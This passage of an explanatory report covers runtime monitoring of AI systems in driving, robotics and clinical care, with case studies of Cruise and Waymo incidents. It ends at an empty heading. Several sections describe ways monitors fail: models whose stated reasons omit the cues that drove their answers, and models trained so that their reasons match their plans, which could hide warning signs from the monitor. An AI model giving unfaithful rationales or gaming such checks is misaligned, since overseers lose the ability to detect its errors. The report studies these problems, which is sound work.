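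The stated reasons of such models can still agree with their planned paths. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION in the CARLA driving simulator. At low speeds, when ORION's stated reason was to accelerate, its planned action agreed 96.5% of the time. Another test used a reason that made ORION plan a shorter path. Shuffling the words of that reason into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

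Alpamayo 1.5's actions agreed with its reasons less often, but its reasons did influence its actions. On an empty road in simulation, the researchers inserted a false reason to brake for a car, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position. The effect may be smaller on real roads, because the model had not trained on CARLA's simulated images and may have relied on them less than it would on real ones. Some of the mismatches were harmless because the vehicle had already slowed to a crawl while its reason still called for slowing down.

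*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that stated reasons had almost no influence on driving paths in the two models it tested for this. Reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration led to nearly identical paths whenever the model had camera images or a record of its own motion. The influence of a stated reason therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

Measuring agreement can be difficult too. Manalu and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 went in its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%). They judged direction by the side on which the path ended, which can give the wrong answer on a bend, as in the worked example. *Drive the Thoughts*, which uses lane-based labels and covers all manoeuvres with sound reasons, reports a mismatch rate of 26%.

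A monitor can use a stated reason even if the reason does not control the action. One check looks for mismatches between the reason and the planned path. It works best when the reason is a partly independent reading of the scene, because if the path always followed the reason, the two would never disagree, and the check would miss every case in which both were wrong. Checking the reason against the scene requires the plan to depend on the reason, because otherwise a false claim about a traffic light would not indicate a bad plan.

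Developers who train a model's stated reasons to agree with its planned path risk making the monitor less useful. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several driving models whose training rewards this agreement. If a model earns the reward by fitting its reason to whatever path it has chosen, mismatches will become rarer without the plans becoming safer, and the monitor will no longer be able to rely on them as a warning.

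### Rationales from clinical assistants

The same checks apply to a language model that advises doctors. Suppose it recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidney function has worsened. A monitor can check that the new dose is lower, that the laboratory results show the decline, and that the model gives the same reason when the notes appear in a different order. The evidence should often be easier to check than in driving, because much of it is already text and numbers.

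A rationale can pass all three checks and still omit what drove the advice. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which cues shifted general-purpose language models' answers by up to 36%, although the written reasoning never mentioned those cues. In a hospital, such a cue might be a diagnosis suggested in a referral letter, which the assistant could adopt and then justify entirely from the symptoms.

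Neither that figure nor the driving results show how often this happens with clinical advice. Measuring it would take a similar experiment on patient records, adding or removing the suggested diagnosis and comparing both the advice and the rationale. A doctor who reads only the rationale could not notice the suggested diagnosis's influence.

### Comparing concepts with the predicted class

A monitor can also use words with an image classifier that produces none. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tested this on photographs of ten kinds of vehicle and animal. Their monitor works as follows:

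1. Take the classifier's internal numbers for a new image and convert them into the form used by CLIP, a model that scores how well images match phrases.
2. Score 18 concepts, such as "wheels", "metallic" and "ears", and record which of each pair scores higher. A truck should score higher on wheels than on ears.
3. Compare this pattern with two templates for the predicted class, one from images that the classifier got right and one from images that it got wrong.
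4. Raise an alarm if the pattern is closer to the template for wrong answers.

Closeness is the number of comparisons that are true in both the image and the template, divided by the number true in either. With 18 concepts and no ties, 153 comparisons are true for any image. If a template has 140 true comparisons and shares 120 of them with the image, the closeness is 120/(153 + 140 − 120) = 0.69.

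The paper's introduction reports a detection accuracy of about 80%, but the overall row in its results shows that the monitor flagged only 16.3% of misclassified images, along with 4.9% of correctly classified ones. The rows for individual classes show 50–100% of errors caught, with false alarm rates between 4% and 92%. These figures cannot average out to the overall row. Each class row is also based on very few errors, since the test portion contained only about 40. By either set of figures, only about one alarm in ten would have been correct.

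The study's data suggest that comparing the classifier's answers with CLIP's would make a much better monitor. CLIP, used directly as a classifier, was right on 98.8% of the test images, including 145 of the 163 that the original classifier got wrong. An alarm whenever the two disagreed would have caught at least 89% of the errors, with roughly 42 false alarms among more than 4,800 correct answers. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too demanding to run alongside the classifier. That may be true on a small device, but a hospital that analyses a few hundred scans a day could probably run both.

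The concept monitor did better on images the researchers had deliberately altered to fool the classifier, catching 63–74% for most types of attack. The images were all stored photographs of everyday subjects, so the results are weak evidence of its value for road scenes or medical scans.

### Reading progress from a robot's internal activations

A monitor of a vision-language-action model can also use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its words. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Progress Probes P²* with π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm. They recorded its activations during successful attempts at a task and fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that estimates how much of the task remains. The correct value at step t of an attempt lasting T steps is 1 − t/T, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

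During a new attempt, the monitor calculates

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful attempt)

If successful attempts take 200 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 120. If the probe estimates that 75% remains, the score is the difference, 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds its threshold.

The table shows AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones in simulation. The last column covers tasks the monitors were not trained on.

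| Monitor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE, a classifier of the activations that also learns from failures | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Unusual camera images | 0.881 | 0.667 |

The probe's main advantages are that it needs no examples of failure and works well on new tasks. It adds only 0.026 milliseconds of computing time, because the model has already produced the activations. But its warnings were often late. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, it had caught 19% of failures by the halfway point of an attempt and 64% by the end.

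The team also tested the probe on a real robot arm in 120 attempts at six tasks. The paper reports that the probe's average AUROC for judging individual moments was 0.78, against 0.69 for a monitor that looks for unusual activations. But the scores it lists for the six tasks average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for the other monitor, which would put the probe behind. The result for new tasks is more consistent, with the probe scoring 0.81 and the other monitor 0.69.

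None of the competing monitors simply measured elapsed time. A failing robot often keeps trying until its time runs out, so an alarm for unusually long attempts might also separate many failures from successes. Bhardwaj's team did not test whether the activations improve failure detection beyond what elapsed time and the robot's movements allow. In a comparison of this kind for a driving model, the model's internal numbers added nothing significant.

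Progress is also a natural measure only for tasks with a definite end. Staying in a lane has no usual finishing time to compare against, so a driving monitor would have to estimate something else from the activations, such as the time left before the car leaves the lane.

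## From an alert to a safeguard

A factory might tolerate a robot monitor that interrupts 5% of successful attempts with a false alarm. But a car's monitor may check a new window of time every second, so the same rate would produce 180 false alarms an hour, which is roughly what ThirdEye's threshold allows in normal driving. Before engineers can attach an action to an alert, they need to know how many of the alerts will be real.

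### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a car would fail once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and its monitor catches 99% of failures. In 1,000 hours the monitor raises 180,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 true ones, so about one alarm in 182,000 is real. Perfect recall would barely help, because only about one alarm in 180,000 would be real. The monitor has to raise fewer false alarms, and the table compares some ways of doing that, with invented recall figures for the stricter thresholds.

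| Monitor | False alarms per hour | Recall | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-second windows, 5% false alarm rate | 180 | 99% | 1 in 182,000 |
| Stricter threshold, 0.1% | 3.6 | 90% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Even stricter threshold, 0.01% | 0.36 | 80% | 1 in 450 |
| Ten-second windows, 5% | 18 | 99% | 1 in 18,200 |
| Two monitors must agree, unrelated errors | 9 | 98% | 1 in 9,200 |
| Two monitors must agree, errors correlated at 0.5 | 94.5 | 98.5% | 1 in 96,000 |

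A stricter threshold reduces false alarms the most, but it also causes the monitor to miss more failures. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 1,000 hours, or one in 3.6 million windows. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this limit, a team would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

Longer windows help only if the false alarm rate per window stays the same. If the monitor keeps the highest of ten one-second scores and the threshold doesn't move, about 40% of normal windows (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would raise an alarm, assuming the scores are independent. That is still 144 false alarms an hour. Waiting for a ten-second window to end can also use up the time the car had to brake.

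Requiring two monitors to agree works well if they make unrelated mistakes. If each has a false alarm rate of p, and ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, both raise a false alarm at once with probability

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0, this is 0.25%, a twentieth of the original rate. With ρ = 0.5 it is 2.6%, so the second monitor removes less than half of the false alarms. Low sun, for example, will often cause errors in both monitors if they read the same camera. Shared errors also limit the opposite rule, which raises an alarm when either monitor does. That rule is meant to catch more failures, but it can't catch those that both monitors miss. With unrelated errors, it also nearly doubles the false alarms, to 351 an hour.

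In hospitals, a much larger share of alarms can be real, because some clinical models are wrong fairly often. If a model misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, a monitor with 99% recall and a 5% false alarm rate flags 99 of the misread scans and 45 of the others, so about seven in ten alarms are real.

Even a very unreliable alarm can justify a cheap action. If the action always prevents the failure, it is worthwhile when

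(chance that the alarm is real) × (harm of the failure) > (harm of the action)

When one alarm in 4,000 is real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the failure is more than 4,000 times as bad as a needless response. That might be true for easing off the accelerator for a second but probably not for stopping on a motorway, so a sensible design has a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

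### Safety against availability

A system can avoid every bad output by giving no output at all, so researchers have to measure how many good outputs a monitor discards. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did this for aircraft landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their model finds the runway in a camera image. On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen in training, it made an error on 20.2% of the images by a strict standard of accuracy.

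They added three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal landing. The second compared the image's brightness, colour saturation and similar properties with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections. The table is calculated from the paper's results.

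| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal numbers | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught half of the errors by rejecting 41% of the images, but rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The monitors of position and image properties did hardly better than chance. Adding them to the internal monitor raised the share of images rejected from 11% to 41% and cut the error rate among accepted images by less than half a percentage point. Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, but three monitors that rejected images at random would show much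 the same pattern.

One argument for the position monitor is that an aircraft outside its approved approach shouldn't rely on the system even when the system is right. The image monitor, for its part, was built for conditions mostly missing from this test set. When the team added noise, fog or blur, the image monitor caught far more errors, though often by rejecting nearly everything. With medium noise, the model failed on 60% of images, and the monitor caught all of these failures because it rejected every image. With medium frosted blur, it caught only about a sixth of the errors. The team concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

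Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor to catch cases where an object detector misses a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal numbers with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and learns from labelled examples which mismatches go with a missed person. On ordinary photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted.

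That is a large gain, but the monitor only signals that the detector is unreliable, and something else must then find the missing person. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person, so the monitor probably rejects many crowded scenes, where a car most needs its detector. The 84.5% figure also doesn't show how often the system would have to operate without the detector.

The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the share of people detected rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. Most of these are irrelevant to a car, but bad weather is relevant, and there the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion reports 85% on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which its own results contradict.

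### Safeguards, from seconds to months

The available safeguards differ mainly in how much time they need.

| Safeguard | Typical trigger | Who decides | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car slows down | One fairly high score | Software | Forces traffic behind to brake |
| Car stops | Very high or lasting score | Software | Another vehicle hits it, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Car asks for help | Scene the software cannot resolve, with time to spare | Driver or remote operator | The person responds too late or misjudges the scene |
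| Clinical tool withholds its output | Low confidence or unusual input | Software, at a threshold the hospital sets | A clinician takes silence as reassurance |
| Clinical tool refers the case | Low confidence or unusual input | Specialist | Delays this patient and lengthens the queue |
| Team restricts the model | Poor results at one site or in one group | Clinical or safety lead | Some patients or routes lose a useful tool |
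| Team rolls the model back | New errors after an update | Engineers and safety lead | Old faults return |
| Team retrains the model | Lasting change, confirmed with labels | Engineers and safety lead | The new model learns from faulty data |

Most monitoring studies do not cover what happens after an alert, according to Ferreira and colleagues. In their survey, the most common response is to switch to a simpler controller that does not use the suspect model. This is hard in a car, because even a simple controller needs the locations of pedestrians. Cars therefore tend to brake or return control to the driver. Both can be dangerous, since emergency braking can cause a crash on a motorway and a driver may not be ready to react within a second or two.

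Slowing down is a good early response because it makes later responses safer. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 6 from 30 km/h. Slowing down also gives the car time to collect more images before it has to decide whether to stop.

Sometimes the system can give a safer answer instead of none. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a model that can't tell whether an object is a car or a truck could report "vehicle", which may be enough for the rest of the system to keep a safe distance. If fog is the problem, software can try to remove the haze from the image. Such repairs depend on identifying the cause correctly, and the cleaned-up image may still not show a pedestrian who was hidden by the fog.

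Clinical decisions usually allow more time, and withholding a doubtful prediction seems the obvious choice. Developers tend to assume that the clinician will then decide as if the tool did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in an online survey of 259 American clinicians. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, at first without AI. Then about half saw all of a model's predictions, while the others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones.

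The team used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the experiment simulated a monitor that caught every error. To imitate false alarms, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The table covers decisions on cases where the monitor would withhold the model's prediction.

| | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
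|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. The team suggests that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference. The cases were presented online, with no patients at risk. Still, the harm arose with a nearly perfect monitor, so better detection would not remove it. A hospital could try wording the message as a request to check for the condition, then measure whether missed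 treatments fall.

The team that runs the model handles the slower safeguards. It can restrict the model to the sites where it still works, return to an earlier version or retrain it, in some cases under a plan that a regulator has approved in advance. Ferreira and colleagues recommend saving the cases that a monitor flags and using them for retraining. Unless the team also saves a random sample of unflagged cases, the new data will contain none of the failures that the monitor missed. Retraining can also make a model worse at tasks it used to do well. If staff prevented harm by acting on the model's warnings, retraining on the recorded outcomes may make it less likely to give similar warnings.

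### Whether explanations help clinicians resist a bad model

When a tool does show its prediction, the last safeguard is the clinician who can overrule it. An explanation ought to help, because a doctor who sees that the model used an irrelevant part of the image has a reason to ignore its answer. Sarah Jabbour and others tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the trial involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

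The clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. They saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model reported pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. The table shows the change from that baseline. The value for the biased model with explanations comes from Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

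| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians had lost to the biased model. For the model that relied on age, they correctly highlighted low bone density, well away from any pneumonia. A faithful explanation wasn't enough, because the clinician also had to recognise that bones are a poor reason to diagnose a lung infection, and then act on that. The shortcuts here were also cruder than many that a real model might learn.

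Explanations can do more when the model is sound. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy patients) of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who saw only the model's output. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from healthy patients, where accuracy would have risen from about 68% to 77%. The explanations seem to have helped radiologists dismiss false positives, but they did not help them find more diseased cases.

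*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses this result to argue that explanations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones even if they can't reliably expose a shortcut. That is a fair reading of one experiment, but other studies have found smaller effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps to AI was not statistically significant.

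Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw images and heatmaps explaining it. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them. Nothing the team knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

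This under-reliance is the opposite of the problem in the biased-model trial, so an explanation that simply made people trust models more would fix one and worsen the other. Clinicians need to examine advice more closely when it is wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* measured where 19 intensive-care doctors looked in a simulated ward. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe advice than to safe advice, but no more attention to the explanations beside unsafe advice than to those beside safe advice. The time they spent looking at the explanations was also unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were.

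Clinicians can doubt an AI recommendation and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

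The form of an explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared formats of written explanation for radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the study, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

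### Alert fatigue

These experiments are short, and they show people a handful of cases. A nurse on a ward may receive alerts for years. Alert fatigue sets in when so many prove false that staff stop responding, and the effect on safety is simple to calculate:

failures acted on = (monitor's recall) × (share of true alerts that staff answer)

If a monitor has 80% recall and staff answer half of its true alerts, it can protect at most 40% of the patients affected by failures. Suppose the hospital then lowers the alert threshold. Recall rises to 90%, but because of the extra false alarms, staff answer only 40% of true alerts. They now respond to 36% of failures, down from 40%, even though recall has improved.

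There is less direct evidence of alert fatigue than the frequency of the complaint suggests. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that clinicians with little trust in a tool sometimes dismissed its alerts. Some studies also found that trust fell sharply after people saw a system make errors, even when it was performing as well as expected. Both findings are consistent with alert fatigue, but neither shows how people's responses change as false alarms accumulate. Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue a key challenge and say that their monitor reduces it by ignoring harmless unfamiliar inputs, but they tested it on stored images, with nobody receiving the alarms.

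A hospital can collect the missing evidence itself by logging whether staff open each alert, how long they take and what they do next. If the share of alerts that staff answer falls month after month, the hospital has a reason to raise the threshold or send the alerts to fewer people, even if the model has not changed.

### Finding the cause after an alarm

An explanation that is too unreliable to trigger alerts can still help find the cause once another monitor has raised one. A detector has to avoid false alarms across millions of uneventful time windows, but an engineer who already knows that something is wrong needs only a short list of possible causes, even if several turn out to be wrong.

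In Meta's advertising models, tracking feature importance gave imprecise alarms, but after an alarm, the 30 top-ranked features included 68% of the corrupted ones. A random 30 of the roughly 1,000 features would have included about 3%.

After an alarm, a team might proceed as follows:

1. Rule out faults in the sensors, the data feeds and the log itself.
2. Rank the features by how far their attributions have moved, and look at the raw inputs of those at the top.
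3. Restore the suspect feature's old values in some logged cases, and check whether the predictions return to normal.
4. Choose a safeguard that fits the cause.

Diagnosing the cause of an alert correctly helps staff choose the right fix. At the Mayo Clinic, staff could fix the missing troponin tests by linking a new laboratory code. If they had retrained the model instead, it would have learned to make predictions without a useful blood test. A lasting change in the patients, however, would require a new threshold or new training data.

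Attributions can also suggest the wrong cause of a failure. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the features that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to wrong ones, but warns that the two lists may overlap. If a model relies heavily on age, for example, age will appear on both lists. After a pure concept shift, the team will need labels to find the cause.

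The evidence that attributions help engineers diagnose faults is more encouraging than the evidence that they help detect them, but it comes mostly from individual incidents and planted faults. Neither Google's account nor Meta's compares engineers who had the attributions with engineers who did not. A better test would give two groups of engineers the same alarms and logs, show the attributions to only one group, and record how long each group took to find the fault and how often it blamed the wrong feature.

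## How self-driving fleets are monitored on public roads

A robotaxi company can act on an alert faster than most organisations that use AI. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States, owns its cars and writes their software. In November 2025 it updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks. But a fast update helps only if the company has found the right fault. Two failures, one at Waymo and one at its former competitor Cruise, show how hard it can be to find.

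### From an incident to a new release

Waymo uses one AI system to review another. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a Driver, which controls the car, a Critic, which evaluates the Driver, and a Simulator. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, and Waymo trains the Driver to handle the same situations better. The new version must pass tests in the Simulator before it goes on the road. A later Waymo post (2026) adds that the Critic looks for undesirable driving both in simulation and on the road.

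Waymo tests new software in closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to what the Driver does. Replaying a recording would not be a fair test, because the other vehicles would repeat their recorded movements whatever the new software did. If the recorded car drove past a stopped school bus but the new version waited behind it, the vehicles following would drive through the waiting car. Engineers can also vary the scene, for example by adding a child who steps out from behind the bus.

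Waymo checks its self-driving system against twelve acceptance criteria before a major change, including a software update that affects safety, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) explains that such results are predictions until the software is in use. Waymo later compares them with what happened on the road. Companies across the industry struggle to decide when the evidence is good enough. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) had trouble reproducing failures, and the study found no generally effective way to define "safe enough".

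Waymo is less specific about what prompts it to review an incident. In its recall report on school buses, it credits "field monitoring" with finding the first case but does not explain what the monitor measured. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW monitors its cars that can drive themselves in limited conditions. A team working around the clock analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a safe stop because it can't continue normally. BMW also has criteria for shutting the system off on any stretch of road where unexpected incidents cluster. This is a drift monitor that counts a single kind of event by location, without needing explanations of the software's decisions.

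An operator can also restrict its cars before it has a permanent fix. NHTSA (2026) describes a recall of Waymo software because cars using it could slow for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. While Waymo worked on a remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. All affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April 2026.

### Remote assistance

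A driverless car that is unsure what to do can ask a person for help, which Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares to phoning a friend. The remote assistant answers a question or suggests a path, while the car's software keeps driving. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked several companies how this works. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

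According to Waymo's reply to the senator, about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 43. Assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. An available assistant usually answers within seconds, and the car may reject the advice. In most cases the car resolves the question before the answer arrives.

Requests for help are therefore a runtime alert with a human fallback. They could also signal drift, because a sudden rise suggests a change on the roads or in the software. Waymo records every exchange and tracks how often requests occur by city and time of day, but it declined to give the senator the figures, calling them trade secrets.

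A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this fallback can fail. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that they can proceed. Some lights were out by noon but caused little trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

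In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that a fleet of 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark traffic lights. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests from cars about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

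The new alert is a simple count, and it addresses a problem that better detection in each car would not fix. One cause made hundreds of cars uncertain at once, so staffing that is adequate on a normal day was too low. If the cars send fewer questions, the assistants have less work, but no person checks some of the junctions where the cars had been uncertain.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

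On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching about 7 mph.

Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report, filed the following month. The collision-detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car then pulled out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after some collisions, when it should have stayed still. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the woman's lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track her.

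Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their collision software so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar situation with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Regulators also objected to how Cruise had reported the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA because its early crash reports had left out the dragging. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

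No official finding covers what might have given an earlier warning, so the rest of this account is analysis. Counting past incidents would almost certainly not have helped. Cruise's fleet had driven about five million miles without a human driver, and the company's own estimate implies between 0.05 and 0.5 earlier cases over that distance. The warning had to come from either a test before release or a check while the car was briefly stopped.

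A simple consistency check might have been enough to keep the car still. The software had been tracking a pedestrian ahead of the car, registered an impact, and then lost track of her. In that situation, a rule could prevent the car from moving until a person had looked at the camera images. The stopped car would block a lane, but that is minor compared with the harm of moving.

An explanation could have helped only if another part of the software had checked it. The classification "side impact" was in effect the reason for pulling over, and it conflicted with the pedestrian's last known position. Checking for that conflict would resemble the method described earlier of comparing stated reasons with the scene. A saliency map would have been much less useful, because someone would have had to interpret it within seconds, and the classification may have depended largely on motion sensors rather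 than images.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software is also meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped or were slowing for a school bus then drove past it because the software classified them as blocking it.

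| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's field monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix ahead of schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected cars |
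| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after wrong advice from a remote assistant |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's monitoring found the first case, but the company took another 38 days to decide on a fix, and by then others had noticed too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that a single media report from Atlanta prompted the federal investigation. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere.

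The best outside evidence came from Austin, Texas, where all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras (School Transportation News, 2026). The cameras provided ground-truth labels without relying on Waymo's software to detect its own mistakes. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases are probably a small fraction of the total, because many other places have no such cameras.

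Austin ISD concluded early on that Waymo's fix had failed. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused the district's demand to stop operating during school travel hours.

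Those five cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rollout was not complete until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. The later cases are stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January. That is five more in eight weeks, about three of which were school holidays, so the rate had fallen only from 1.5 to about one per school week. With so few cases, even that fall could be chance. A school district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Waymos "were not learning."

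At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied.

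The matter was still open in late 2026. NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and the agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

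Both statements could be true. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and there have been roughly 35 school weeks since. Most incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Waymo received 12 citations in seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that rate it would have received more than 30 in the 20 or so school weeks since March, so a total of zero suggests real improvement if police and school districts were still watching as closely. The November 2025 fix may not be the cause of that improvement, because Waymo has changed its software since then.

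### Analysis: earlier warnings about the school buses

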